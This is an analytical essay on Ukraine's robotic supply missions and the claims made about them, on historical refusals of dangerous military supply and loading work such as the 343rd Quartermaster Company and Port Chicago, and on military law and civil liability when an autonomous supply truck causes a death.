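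So riskier trips do happen, but the extra risk falls mainly on the machines, and in these cases the soldier waiting at the other end was better off. Soldiers express little regret about losing robots. Hornet called a destroyed one "just a piece of metal", and the Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes the remark "we don't need to feel for them". This attitude is reasonable when the robot is carrying water, but less reassuring when it is carrying a wounded soldier, who cannot steer, may be unconscious, and depends entirely on someone else's judgement about whether the road is safe.

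Cases where the army can hold a position only because robots supply it are harder to detect. The commander might otherwise have had to withdraw the soldiers, but can now keep them there longer, exposed to the same drones. That may be the right military decision, but the supply missions would count as successes however many of those soldiers died.

### Shares of deliveries, and three claims of 30 percent

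Several units say that robots already do most of their supply work.

| Unit or place | Claimed share of deliveries or logistics | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd Assault Brigade | 70% | Lowy Institute |
| 3rd Assault Brigade | 80% | Modern War Institute |
| 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | up to 90% | Bidochko |
| Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad | 90% | Modern War Institute |
| Svoboda battalion, Rubizh Brigade | all, in combat zones | NV |

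None of these reports defines the total, which could be tonnes, trips or requests and may or may not include what aerial drones carry. The brigades that talk to reporters are also among the keenest users of robots. According to Bidochko, the 3rd Assault Brigade says its monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. At about 200 kg a trip, 300 tons would take 1,500 trips, a fifth of all the missions the ministry recorded that month. If one brigade accounted for that much, most others must have been using robots very little.

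The use of robots for evacuation is also uneven. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it now brings all its wounded and dead off the battlefield by robot, yet UA.News reports that robots account for at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations. Both could be true if the UA.News figure also counts transfers further back, between aid stations and hospitals. Either way, nearly all the missions in the monthly totals are probably supply runs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) treats the ministry's 100 percent goal as a target for this year, and even units that depend heavily on robots mostly claim less than that.

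The fall in casualties is the most important number in the case for robots. Rivero writes that the Ukrainian General Staff reports a reduction of up to 30 percent. This figure seems to come from a 2024 General Staff model, made when Ukraine had only about 2,000 robots, so it is better read as a best-case projection than as a measurement.

Two other claims use the same figure, so they are easy to confuse. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, argued that units that make full use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. NV cites a plan to replace up to 30 percent of personnel in the hardest sectors with robots this year. An army that needs fewer infantry at the front may well have fewer casualties, but it could also send the spare soldiers to attack somewhere else.

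### Points for confirmed missions

Units have a reason to record their deliveries, because each confirmed mission earns them points (ePoints) to spend on drones, jamming equipment and more ground robots in the Brave1 Market, an online military shop. By August, units had used the scheme to order robots worth nearly 1.9 billion hryvnia, enough for about 1,900 at Hornet's price.

The scheme gives robots to the units that use them, which is sensible when they are scarce. It also discourages some reckless trips, since a unit that loses its robot on the way gets no points and has one robot fewer. But the points reward trips rather than the delivery of supplies that soldiers at the front need. If every confirmed mission earns the same, a unit does better by sending 200 kg in two trips than in one, and by choosing an easy position over a hard one. Splitting a load can also be sensible, because one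 drone then destroys only half the cargo, so an outsider could not tell from the log why a unit did it.

An operator who calls off a bad trip earns nothing for his unit, which might then go without a new jammer. This incentive to go ahead is probably small compared with the fear of losing a scarce robot, especially near Kupiansk. It would be stronger in quiet sectors, where the robot is likely to come back but the delivery may not be worth making.

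The ministry could reduce these problems by giving points for weight delivered to positions that asked for it. It already has most of what it needs to do this. Order Desk, a new DELTA module in a pilot version, lets soldiers request supplies and records each request's history from approval to delivery. In a month and a half it handled more than 10,000 requests for almost 500 tonnes, or about 50 kg each. If it also recorded who turned a request down and why, those records would be the first good evidence of how often people in robot logistics refuse.

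### The people who load and steer

Remote operators are clearly safer than drivers in the kill zone, but the ministry has published no casualty figures for them, or for the loaders and mechanics. The pilot who drove Dream was 40 kilometres away. Other crews work closer, and Russia looks for them. In the report that claimed 50 robots, TASS also claimed that 45 drone control centres had been destroyed in a single day. That claim is unverified, concerns aerial drone crews, and includes no casualty figures. If it is even partly true, the crews who fly reconnaissance drones over the supply robots may be in more danger than the robots' operators.

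The loaders are the more worrying group, because their work grows with the number of missions. Enough extra trips would cancel the saving in lives in a crewed convoy, but this cannot happen on the road with robots that carry only supplies. Somebody still has to bring each robot to its launch site, though, and soldiers at the other end have to leave cover to collect the load. If drones start following robots to the positions they supply, an extra delivery puts those soldiers at risk even if they never asked for it.

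### Missions and lives saved

The defence ministry says each mission represents lives "potentially saved". 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* quotes President Zelenskyy making the stronger claim that each of the 22,000 missions in his speech saved lives, which would be true only if a soldier would otherwise have died on every one.

To estimate the lives saved, one would multiply the number of missions by the share that soldiers would otherwise have carried out, the number of soldiers each would have taken, and each soldier's chance of dying on a trip. The Lowy Institute's comparison is based on a soldier carrying 20 kg, so a 200 kg load replaces ten soldiers on foot. If soldiers would have made half of October's trips, each with a one in 1,000 chance of dying on a trip, the robots saved about 160 lives that month. If the chance was one in 100, they saved about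 1,600. One would then subtract any extra deaths among loaders and the soldiers who collect the supplies.

These inputs are guesses, and the ministry's totals cannot improve them. The totals do not show which trips the army would have cancelled if it had had to send people, or how many robots set out and never arrived. Hornet thinks his team saves about 13 soldiers a week. He knows the roads and the loads, so his estimate deserves some weight, but he is judging his own work. Monthly casualty figures for supply runs in each sector would be far more useful, but Ukraine has good reason not to publish them during the war.

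Even the low estimate is a large benefit. On roads where drones destroy a robot every third or fourth trip, soldiers making the same trips would very likely die on at least one trip in 1,000.

### Russian supply robots

Russia uses ground robots for the same purposes. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) lists supply and medical evacuation among their key roles, and the Lowy Institute describes a sharp increase in Russian use in the winter of 2025. Russia does not seem to publish monthly totals as Ukraine does, so most figures on Russian use come from Ukraine.

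Ukrainian officials say their forces hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war stood at 3,213 on 23 November. A hit does not always destroy a robot, and different parts of the army may count differently. By either count, Russia has probably sent thousands of robots to the front.

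The officials also say that these losses are forcing Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back into supply runs. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because soldiers at the front need water even when no robot can bring it. Ukraine's units also run short of robots. When Mathematician's company has none left to convert, a commander must either send a soldier, who may refuse to go, or leave the position without supplies.

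## When supply troops and drivers refused

On the night of 12 October 2004, soldiers of the 343rd Quartermaster Company, an American reserve unit that hauled fuel and water in Iraq, returned to Tallil air base with jet fuel they had failed to deliver. Their trucks had broken down at least three times on the trip, and staff at the receiving base had rejected the fuel because they believed it was contaminated. Commanders told the soldiers to take the same fuel to Taji, north of Baghdad, the next day. According to Government Executive's *Breaking Ranks* (2005), the soldiers argued for three hours and then decided not to go.

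### The order to drive to Taji

Taji was about 200 miles away, and the road led into much more dangerous country than the company was used to. In the company's first ten months in Iraq, only one convoy from Tallil had come under fire. The platoon had seven trucks for the run, none armoured, and the soldiers said three were not roadworthy. Staff Sergeant Michael Butler, who had served for 24 years, told his wife it was a suicide mission.

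His wife said in *U.S. Troops Still Without Armor* (Banerjee and Hart, 2004) that the soldiers had complained to their commanders about the trucks for months. She told The Village Voice in *The Soldiers Who Said No* that the trucks were already breaking down on the drive from South Carolina to the company's training base in Georgia. Yet the company had passed its readiness check before leaving for Iraq, with a score of 90 percent for equipment, the lowest that would have let it deploy.

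Accounts differ on how many soldiers refused. Lumpkin's *Army platoon refuses to go on mission* reports that the Army first said that 19 had missed a 7 a.m. formation on 13 October, but that only some of them had refused to join the convoy. Two days later Brigadier General James Chambers, who ran the command that supplied the forces in Iraq, put the number at 18, and most later reports use that figure.

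They also differ on whether the soldiers acted together. Specialist Major Coates, one of the 18, said that everyone had made an individual decision (CNN's *Reservist says soldiers did not refuse mission out of fear* (2004)). Patricia McCook, whose husband was a sergeant in the platoon, said the soldiers had made "a united front". Coates had reason to deny that they acted together, because the military can treat a joint refusal as mutiny and punish it more harshly. The 18 absences followed three hours of argument, which looks more like a shared decision than 18 separate ones, though some soldiers may have decided alone.

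### Four objections

The soldiers and their families objected to the armour, the condition of the trucks, the escort and the fuel. The Army accepted the objection about the armour and part of the one about the trucks' condition, but denied those about the escort and the fuel.

Chambers agreed that the company's trucks had no armour, and said they were among the last in his command to get it because they usually worked in less dangerous parts of Iraq. In December, however, an Army spokesman told the Associated Press that the area where the company drove was "no less dangerous than any other location in Iraq" (Sun Journal (2004)). If the spokesman was right, the company had waited for armour for a bad reason. Even if Chambers was right, his reason no longer applied once the company was ordered to Taji.

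Investigators found some of the maintenance complaints credible, but the press reports do not say whether the investigators agreed that three of the seven trucks were unfit.

Relatives said the convoy lacked a proper armed escort. In CNN's *Briefing From U.S. Military Officials in Baghdad* (2004), Chambers replied that every convoy had one, usually with one gun truck for every five vehicles. At that ratio, the seven trucks would have had one or two gun trucks. He was describing his command's general practice, but the Pentagon's news service reported that he also said all protection measures were in place for this convoy (Gilmore, 2004, *Alleged Troop Mutiny Was 'Isolated Incident,' General Says*). The soldiers may have meant that one or two gun trucks were too few for that road.

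The dispute about the fuel is harder to settle. Rick Shealey, whose son Scott was in the platoon, said that diesel had got into the jet fuel and that the soldiers asked their commander what would happen if it went into a helicopter. Chambers said the fuel was good. He said military trucks run their fuel through a separator, but a separator removes water and would not remove diesel from jet fuel. His better evidence was that somebody had pumped the fuel into storage bags and checked it. That suggests the check came after the fuel reached Taji, too late to help the soldiers decide.

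Chambers also said he believed one of the trucks had a sign reading "DF2", the code for commercial diesel, although it carried JP8, a military fuel that aircraft also use. A base expecting JP8 might have turned the truck away because of the sign. Chambers did not say this had happened. When a reporter asked whether somebody had rejected the fuel for a reason other than contamination, he explained the sign without answering yes or no. If the sign was the cause, the soldiers were wrong about the fuel but had good reason to suspect it. Their commanders could have had it tested before sending it out again.

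### How dangerous was the trip?

Chambers said at the same briefing that his command had an average of 250 convoys on the road each day, with 2,500 to 3,000 vehicles and more than 5,000 soldiers. Officers in the command told The Christian Science Monitor that insurgents carried out between five and 20 ambushes a day. If each ambush hit a different convoy, between 2 and 8 percent of convoys came under attack each day. The command had lost 33 soldiers since February.

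Chambers's average of 250 convoys a day is also better evidence than the unsourced figure of 170 that StrategyPage published the following year. At his rate, Iraq would have had about 91,000 convoys a year. The Army counted 994 resupply casualties there in fiscal 2004, or about one for every 92 convoys, though Chambers's average may count a convoy twice if it spent two days on the road.

An ordinary supply run was therefore nothing like a suicide mission. The run to Taji was more dangerous than average because it went past Baghdad in slow, unarmoured trucks that might break down on the most dangerous stretch, but nobody published a figure for the risk on that road.

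Other soldiers from the company took the fuel to Taji later the same day. Government Executive reports that they were Montana National Guardsmen and arrived without incident. Their safe arrival is weak evidence that the order was reasonable, because a reckless order could have had the same result. Even if the trip was five times as dangerous as the highest average above, it would still have had a 60 percent chance of passing without an ambush.

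### Repairs, armour and punishment

The Army ordered the whole company to stop its missions, and Chambers expected the halt to last 10 to 14 days. Mechanics were to inspect every vehicle to see which needed steel plates, while the soldiers retrained. By January 2005 all the company's vehicles had received armour upgrades. Sergeant Larry McCook, whom the Army had moved to another unit, was soon driving an armoured fuel truck in good condition, and he told his wife it was like going from a Yugo to a Cadillac.

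The Army knew before the refusal that its trucks lacked armour. In November 2003 it had decided that it needed at least 3,780 truck armour kits for Iraq. The kits did not arrive until 2005, and crews finished installing them about 18 months after the decision (Stars and Stripes (2006)). GAO blamed the delay partly on funding, contracts for fewer kits than the Army needed, and slow installation on tankers. The Army had approved requirements for truck armour as early as 1996.

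The 343rd probably gained an earlier place in the queue for armour. Chambers had more than 4,000 large trucks, all delivered without armour, and his mechanics were cutting plates for them by hand. If steel and welders were scarce, another company that had not refused may have waited longer. The gain in safety across the command would then be smaller than the gain to the 343rd, and might be zero. The change in order would still be worthwhile if the 343rd was now driving on more dangerous roads than the company it overtook.

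The effect of the refusal is also hard to separate from that of the publicity. Several soldiers rang home immediately, and Specialist Amber McClenny left a message asking her mother to "raise pure hell". Two days after the refusal, the story reached the newspapers and the Army announced the stand-down. This was less than three weeks before a presidential election in which troops' equipment was an issue. That December Specialist Thomas Wilson, a National Guardsman who hadn't refused anything, asked Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, in front of 2,300 troops why they had to dig through landfills for scrap to armour their vehicles. The Pentagon responded the next day with details of its efforts. Public embarrassment may have prompted the official response in both cases, with the refusal serving to attract publicity.

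The company's commander left her post at her own request and took another job in Iraq. The Army said it did not suspect her of misconduct. It disciplined 23 soldiers without a court-martial, under Article 15 of the military code. According to The Daily Star's *18 US soldiers punished for refusing duty in Iraq* (2004), that article allows up to a month's detention, the loss of up to a month's pay, extra duties and a reduction in rank. The Army would not say how it punished each soldier. It discharged none of them, although Scott Shealey, one of the five it had transferred as suspected ringleaders, had told his parents he would be discharged.

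The families and the Army also disagreed about what happened immediately after the refusal. Relatives said that armed guards had held the soldiers in a tent. In the Los Angeles Times article *Army Reserve Unit Reportedly Balked at Risky Mission in Iraq*, an Army spokesman said that nobody was under arrest or guard, and that the Army had moved some soldiers to keep witnesses apart. A month later, CNN's *Army* (2004), an Associated Press report, said that about 18 of the soldiers had been held for nearly two days. That supports the families' claim that soldiers were held, but not their claim about armed guards.

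The punishment was lenient by military standards, since wilful disobedience in wartime can carry the death penalty. Before the decision, a senior Army lawyer told The Christian Science Monitor that the refusal was indefensible, but warned against a harsh response in front of the other troops because the problem was "systemic". The soldiers may therefore have been punished lightly partly because many other drivers had the same complaints. A soldier with an unusual complaint, even a sound one, could not count on the same treatment.

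### What the refusal cost

Chambers said the delay did not affect the forces his command supplied, which is believable. Even if all seven trucks were the largest size on the Kuwait supply route, they would have held about 56,000 gallons, less than 6 percent of his command's daily deliveries, and the fuel arrived only hours late.

The Montana guardsmen bore more of the burden, because they faced the danger that the 18 had refused to face. If insurgents had killed one of them, the public would have judged the refusal very differently, though the decision itself would have been no better or worse. Other companies presumably also took on the 343rd's work during the stand-down.

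Commanders worried more about the example the refusal set. James Carafano, a historian at the Heritage Foundation, told RFE/RL that soldiers in the Second World War had fought in tanks inferior to the Germans', and that poor equipment was no excuse for not doing the job. Veterans who called the company's headquarters in Rock Hill, South Carolina, thought the soldiers should have carried out the mission and complained afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Town Musters Up Outrage, Sympathy for Defiant Unit*.

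Complaining is good advice where complaints get an answer, but by the families' account, these soldiers had already tried it for months. An army that forbids refusal needs some other way for a driver to get a bad truck off the road, and the 343rd's seems to have been poor. The company had changed commanders at least seven times since 1999, and 60 days before it left for Iraq, nearly a fifth of its soldiers were new to the unit. Many of them therefore had little reason to trust that anyone would act on a complaint.

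### The same order with empty cabs

If the platoon had driven the seven trucks remotely from Tallil, with an escort of crewed gun trucks, some of its objections would have disappeared and others would have grown stronger.

| Objection | Army's response | With nobody in the supply trucks |
|---|---|---|
| No armour | Accepted | Matters much less, except for the escort |
| Three trucks unfit for the road | Accepted in part | Matters at least as much, since a stalled truck has no crew to repair it |
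| Weak escort | Denied | Fewer lives depend on it, but insurgents could destroy or rob the trucks more easily |
| Contaminated fuel | Denied | No change for whoever uses the fuel |

Whether remote drivers would have refused depends on why the real drivers did, and the families disagree about that. Shealey said his son had told him that the fuel was "the whole reason". Jackie Butler and Patricia McCook said their husbands had talked about the trucks and the lack of armour, and had not mentioned the fuel in their first calls. If Shealey was right, a crew at a control station could have refused for the same reason, but if the wives were right, remote drivers would probably have sent the trucks to Taji despite any doubts about the fuel.

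The soldiers probably had different reasons for refusing. If so, the frightened ones helped those who were worried about the fuel, because 18 absent drivers stopped the convoy when three or four might not have. Danger to drivers can force commanders to pay attention to problems unrelated to the drivers' safety. It also attracted newspaper coverage, because wives and mothers said the Army was sending their relatives to die. A complaint about a mislabelled tanker would probably have received less coverage.

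However, removing the drivers would remove most of the danger, and with it most of the reason to refuse. If the fuel was good, as Chambers said, the remote convoy would have delivered it on time without risking drivers' lives. An army could also replace some of what the drivers knew. Sensors can report an overheating engine, and a dispatcher's computer can flag a load that another base has rejected. But the commanders at Tallil already had this information, because the soldiers had spent three hours giving it to them. They ordered the trip anyway, and an automatic warning would have been easier to ignore than 18 people who would not get into their trucks.

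### Port Chicago

The best-known American refusal in military supply involved loaders. On 17 July 1944, ammunition that sailors were loading onto a ship at Port Chicago, near San Francisco, exploded and set off 5,000 tons of explosives. The blast killed 320 people, nearly three-quarters of them Black, according to KQED (2024). The Navy was segregated at the time. In a Navy account, *SECNAV Del Toro Signs Executive Order Exonerating World War II Veterian Sailors*, Bennett (2024) blames the explosion on unsafe handling of the ammunition.

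Several weeks later the Navy ordered the surviving Black sailors to load ammunition again nearby, and they refused to do so without safety precautions, Task & Purpose reports. The Navy convicted 258 of them. It tried 50 together for mutiny and sentenced them to 15 years' hard labour and dishonourable discharges. It later cut the terms to between 17 and 29 months, and by the start of 1946 it had released nearly all of the 50 and let them finish their service (California Insider (2024)).

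On the 80th anniversary of the explosion, in 2024, the Navy exonerated 256 of the 258 men. It had already cleared the other two, one for lack of evidence and the other because of his mental capacity. *Is It Really a Mutiny?*, a 2004 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, claims that Thurgood Marshall, the future Supreme Court justice, won the 50 men's acquittal on appeal. That cannot be right if the Navy still had convictions to set aside in 2024.

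The Navy exonerated the men because of flaws in their trials. It found that they had been tried together despite conflicting interests and had not had a meaningful right to a lawyer. The courts-martial also took place before a Navy inquiry had finished its report on the explosion, which made nineteen recommendations for safer loading and would have helped their defence (Equal Justice Society's *Navy Exonerates the ‘Port Chicago 50’* (2024)). These reasons do not establish a right to refuse dangerous work, so a sailor who refused an unsafe loading order today and got a fair trial could not rely on them.

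The sailors' objection was much stronger than the 343rd's in one respect, because they had seen the work kill hundreds of people a few weeks before, while the drivers feared an attack that might never come. The inquiry's nineteen recommendations confirm that there was plenty to fix, but they were a response to the explosion, so they do not show that the refusal made loading safer. According to the opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, the Navy did redress most of the men's complaints, but the piece's mistake about the appeal is a reason for caution. The clearest result of the refusal for the men themselves was prison. Other people presumably had to load the ammunition, under whatever precautions were in force by then.

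Driverless trucks would have made no difference at Port Chicago, because the danger was on the pier. People who load shells onto unmanned trucks will have the same reason to refuse as the sailors did. They may even become the only people left in the system who can refuse out of fear for their own lives.

The two cases also show how much the response depends on who refuses and how much public attention the case gets. The segregated Navy imprisoned Black sailors for wanting safer work after a disaster. Sixty years later, while television networks covered the story, the Army detained soldiers for at most a month for refusing a convoy on which nobody had yet been hurt.

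### Contract drivers after the April 2004 ambush

Civilian drivers used many of the same roads, and they could refuse more easily than soldiers because they could quit their jobs and go home.

On 9 April 2004, six months before the refusal at Tallil, insurgents west of Baghdad ambushed a fuel convoy heading for the city's airport. Civilians working for KBR, then part of the oil-services company Halliburton, drove the trucks, and Army reservists guarded them. The attackers killed six drivers, and a seventh disappeared. Two soldiers also died, and the insurgents captured a third and later killed him. Some KBR drivers quit after the attack, while others kept driving.

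Injured drivers and the families of the dead sued the companies, arguing that managers had known there was fighting on the route and had sent the trucks anyway. Emails disclosed during the litigation showed that KBR managers had discussed beforehand whether to halt convoys because of the danger. A federal judge dismissed the suits in 2006, ruling that they would require a court to review military decisions. An appeals court revived them in 2008. In 2012, however, it ruled that the federal compensation scheme for contractors injured overseas was the families' only remedy, so no jury decided whether the managers should have refused the trip.

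Quitting protected the driver who left but did little for his replacement. It may have helped other drivers by making drivers scarce, since a company that cannot find drivers has to pay more or ask the Army for better protection. Chambers said in October that convoy protection had become more sophisticated since April, with helicopters overhead in the worst areas and combat units ready to help. He did not say why, and the attacks alone would have justified the change.

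The six drivers would have lived if the trucks had been driverless, which is the strongest case here for taking people out of them. But the managers hesitated mainly because they were worried about their employees. If the company had been risking only trucks and fuel, it would have had little reason to question the Army's schedule, and the soldiers in the escort would still have been on the road.

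### Dockworkers and arms cargoes

People also refuse far from any danger, because they object to what the cargo is for. In May 1920, London dockworkers refused to load the *Jolly George* with munitions for Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia, and the ship sailed without the munitions. In June 2025, dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, refused to load a container of machine-gun parts bound for Israel, saying they did not want to take part in the killing of civilians in Gaza. The ship left without the container. The French government disputed the factual basis of the refusal, saying it had licensed such parts only for re-export.

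The dockworkers at Fos set aside one container and let the rest of the ship's cargo go. Their refusal had little effect on other customers, and it showed the public that the shipment existed. Its effect on the intended recipient is unclear, since a supplier can try another port or send the goods by air. A refusal at a port probably delays a shipment more often than it prevents one, unless workers at several ports act together or a government changes its policy.

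A dockworker's objection to supplying ammunition for a war doesn't depend on whether a person drives the truck at the other end, and a remote driver could share it. But a dockworker in France has a union and a civilian employer, while a soldier who refuses to deliver the ammunition for the same reason faces military discipline. As armies take drivers off the road, civilians who handle the cargo earlier in its journey may keep more freedom to refuse than anyone still in uniform, though they know much less about where a particular box will end up.

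### Refusals that leave no record

These cases are a biased sample, because they are the ones that reached newspapers and courts. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2004) says that American soldiers have refused to drive through dangerous territory in every war that required it. Usually, it says, a senior officer or sergeant has "a vigorous discussion" with them and the mission goes ahead. This is commentary and gives no figures, but it fits what Jackie Butler had heard, that soldiers had disobeyed many direct orders before, but only one soldier at a time. A veteran in Mississippi told the Los Angeles Times that in his day commanders would have dealt with such a refusal locally, and he blamed mobile phones and email for the fuss.

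The public cases of refusal could be biased in either direction. A sergeant who says that his brakes are failing, and gets another truck within the hour, has refused successfully without leaving a record. If there are many like him, the public cases make refusal look more disruptive and less useful than it is. But other soldiers whose refusals went unrecorded must have refused alone and for poor reasons, or refused for good reasons and then given in when an officer shouted at them. If there are many of those, the public cases would make refusal look more justified or more effective than it is.

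The missing cases also include trips that somebody should have refused but nobody did. Chambers's command sent out 250 convoys a day, and in the early months many of the trucks had no armour. Nearly all the crews drove. Some must have thought the risk acceptable, and others must have objected and lost the argument, but only the crew that stayed behind at Tallil had its reasons made public.

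## Who is answerable in law when nobody is driving

The Army did not court-martial the 18 drivers at Tallil, but they would have had a weak defence if it had, because a dangerous order can still be lawful.

### The law on obeying orders

Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the federal statute that governs the US armed forces, make disobedience a crime. Article 90 covers a soldier who "willfully disobeys" a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. Article 92 covers a soldier who fails to obey a lawful regulation, or any other lawful order that he knows about and has a duty to obey. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), the Orders Project's collection of legal texts for lawyers who advise troops, includes both. If a driverless truck killed somebody, a prosecutor would probably turn first to another clause of Article 92, which punishes a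 soldier who is "derelict in the performance of his duties" (*MCM Article 92*).

A soldier on trial for disobedience can argue that the order was unlawful. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals applied this rule to an order to stand at parade rest. The court treats lawfulness as a question of law, so a judge normally decides it, long after the soldier has had to choose whether to obey.

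Taking fuel to an outpost is a military duty, so the inference covers it, whatever the chance of surviving the trip. Armies have to send people into danger, and a general right to refuse would excuse nearly everyone in a battle. A driver at Tallil would have needed a narrower defence. If his truck could not move, he could have pleaded inability, which is a defence under the Manual. If a regulation barred trucks in that condition from the road, he could have argued that his commander had no authority to override it. But Army maintenance rules let a commander authorise limited use of a vehicle with a fault that would normally keep it parked, so that argument might have failed.

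A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, but they need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality". The duty is also narrower for a subordinate who is not competent to judge whether the order is lawful. The Uniform Code of Military Justice contains no criminal penalty for failing to disobey an unlawful order, according to Lawfare, a legal website, so a soldier who obeys an order to run down civilians is tried for killing them.

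Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is similar. A person who commits a crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but Britain and Ukraine have. Article 33 determines only when obedience excuses a crime that the court can try, so it does not help a driver who objects that his truck has no armour.

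These rules were written for people who take orders from other people, so they fit automated supply less neatly. Article 94 treats a joint refusal meant to override military authority as mutiny, but one operator in charge of nine trucks can, alone, stop more cargo than the 18 did. Article 92 refers to an order "issued by a member of the armed forces". If planning software sends out the trucks and no officer adopts its plan, a loader who ignores the plan may not have disobeyed an order, though a prosecutor could still charge him with dereliction.

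### Kelly v. Hegseth

In November 2025 Mark Kelly, a senator and retired Navy captain, appeared with five other Democratic lawmakers in a video for US troops. "Our rules are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," he said, according to KIOS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026). The lawmakers did not name a particular order, but Democrats in Congress were then questioning whether American strikes on suspected drug boats were legal. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". Federal prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury refused.

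Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Kelly in January 2026 and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pay. Hegseth's letter also threatened criminal prosecution if Kelly continued, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). Kelly sued, and federal judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment on 12 February. Leon reasoned that federal courts had never applied the limits on active-duty soldiers' speech to retired soldiers, Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

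The government appealed. Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026) reports that two of the three appeal judges seemed to favour Kelly at a hearing on 7 May. One of them, Florence Pan, called his statement "a textbook example" of what the military academies teach. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that she also said the court probably would not decide what test applies to retired soldiers' speech. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reports that in mid-September the injunction was still in force and the appeal was continuing.

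The case concerns who may tell troops about the rule and has not changed the rule. Kelly's lawyers relied on the Manual's exception for patently illegal orders. Leon's ruling depended on Kelly being retired, so it would do little for a serving sergeant who gave his drivers the same advice. Kelly's statement is accurate about illegal orders but easy to misapply, and a driver who refuses a reckless order because he mistakes it for an illegal one can still go to prison.

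### A tanker kills a villager

The law on orders covers the decision to send a truck, but other rules apply if the truck kills somebody. Suppose an American convoy is driving through a village in a country where US forces are fighting insurgents. Two soldiers in the lead truck control four self-steering tankers, and crewed gun trucks guard the convoy. Nobody is attacking. A man steps into the road 80 metres in front of the third tanker, which is travelling at 40 miles an hour, and it hits and kills him. Investigators find two faults. A contractor's mechanic had refitted the tanker's radar slightly out of line, and the software ignored brief, faint detections because earlier versions kept stopping the truck for dust.

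A soldier at the wheel who reacted in one and a half seconds and braked hard could have stopped in about 59 metres. If the lead crew needed two more seconds to notice the man on a screen, the tanker would have travelled about 95 metres before stopping. So even a lead crew watching the right screen would have been too late to save the man, whom a driver could have saved.

That makes it hard to convict the lead crew. For dereliction, a prosecutor must prove that the crew had a duty to watch the tanker, knew or should have known about that duty, and failed in it deliberately or through negligence. Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a page on a defence lawyer's website, gives a maximum of three months' confinement for negligent dereliction, rising to 18 months and a bad-conduct discharge if it causes death or grievous harm. Negligent homicide and involuntary manslaughter carry longer sentences,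 and manslaughter requires more serious carelessness. But on these facts, the crew's inattention would not have caused the death. The case against them would be stronger if the same tanker had failed to stop for a goat an hour earlier and they had driven on.

The convoy commander is more exposed, because he chose the speed. At 20 miles an hour, even the lead crew could have stopped the tanker in about 39 metres. If the operating instructions set a lower speed for villages and he ignored it, a prosecutor would have a good case for dereliction of duty. The commander could reply that slowing down invites an ambush, and a court might well accept that on a dangerous road. Command responsibility, under which superiors answer for war crimes they should have prevented or punished, would not apply. Nobody committed a war crime here, and the tanker is not the commander's subordinate.

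An officer who approved the trucks for use would be guilty of dereliction only if he had a duty to examine the test results and neglected it. Accepting a known risk is not negligent in itself, since a tanker that stops for every cloud of dust can also get soldiers killed. Military prosecutors generally have five years to bring such charges, so an officer who approved the trucks in 2027 could not be tried for it after a crash in 2033. A court-martial normally could not try a civilian who approved them.

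The family could not usefully sue any of these people in an American court. Since 1988, the government has replaced federal employees as the defendant in suits over harm they cause while doing their jobs, and it can then claim its own immunity. Officers once had to pay damages themselves. In the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas described a Navy captain who seized a Danish ship on the orders of the secretary of the navy. In 1804 the Court ruled that the captain owed the shipowner damages because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised.

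### Suing the contractors

The family has a better chance against the companies, and the *Hencely* case improved it. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army had required contractors to hire Afghans, and had approved this man despite knowing of his past links to the Taliban. But it had also required Fluor to escort him and keep him in view outside his work site. The Army's investigators blamed Fluor's "complacency" and poor supervision, which had let him check out tools he did not need and use them to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor for negligence.

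Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for some wrongs, excludes claims arising from the forces' combatant activities in wartime. The appeals court reasoned that the same policy should protect contractors working under military command. In April 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that the exclusion protects the government's own decisions, and that a contractor can't rely on it for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Hencely has not won damages, but his case can go on.

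The mechanic's employer would be in a similar position to Fluor if the contract required a radar check after every repair and the mechanic skipped it. The family would still have to prove that the company owed the dead man a duty of care, that it was careless, and that a properly aligned radar would have saved him. If the mechanic had mounted the radar that way on the Army's instructions, the company could argue that it was following the government's orders.

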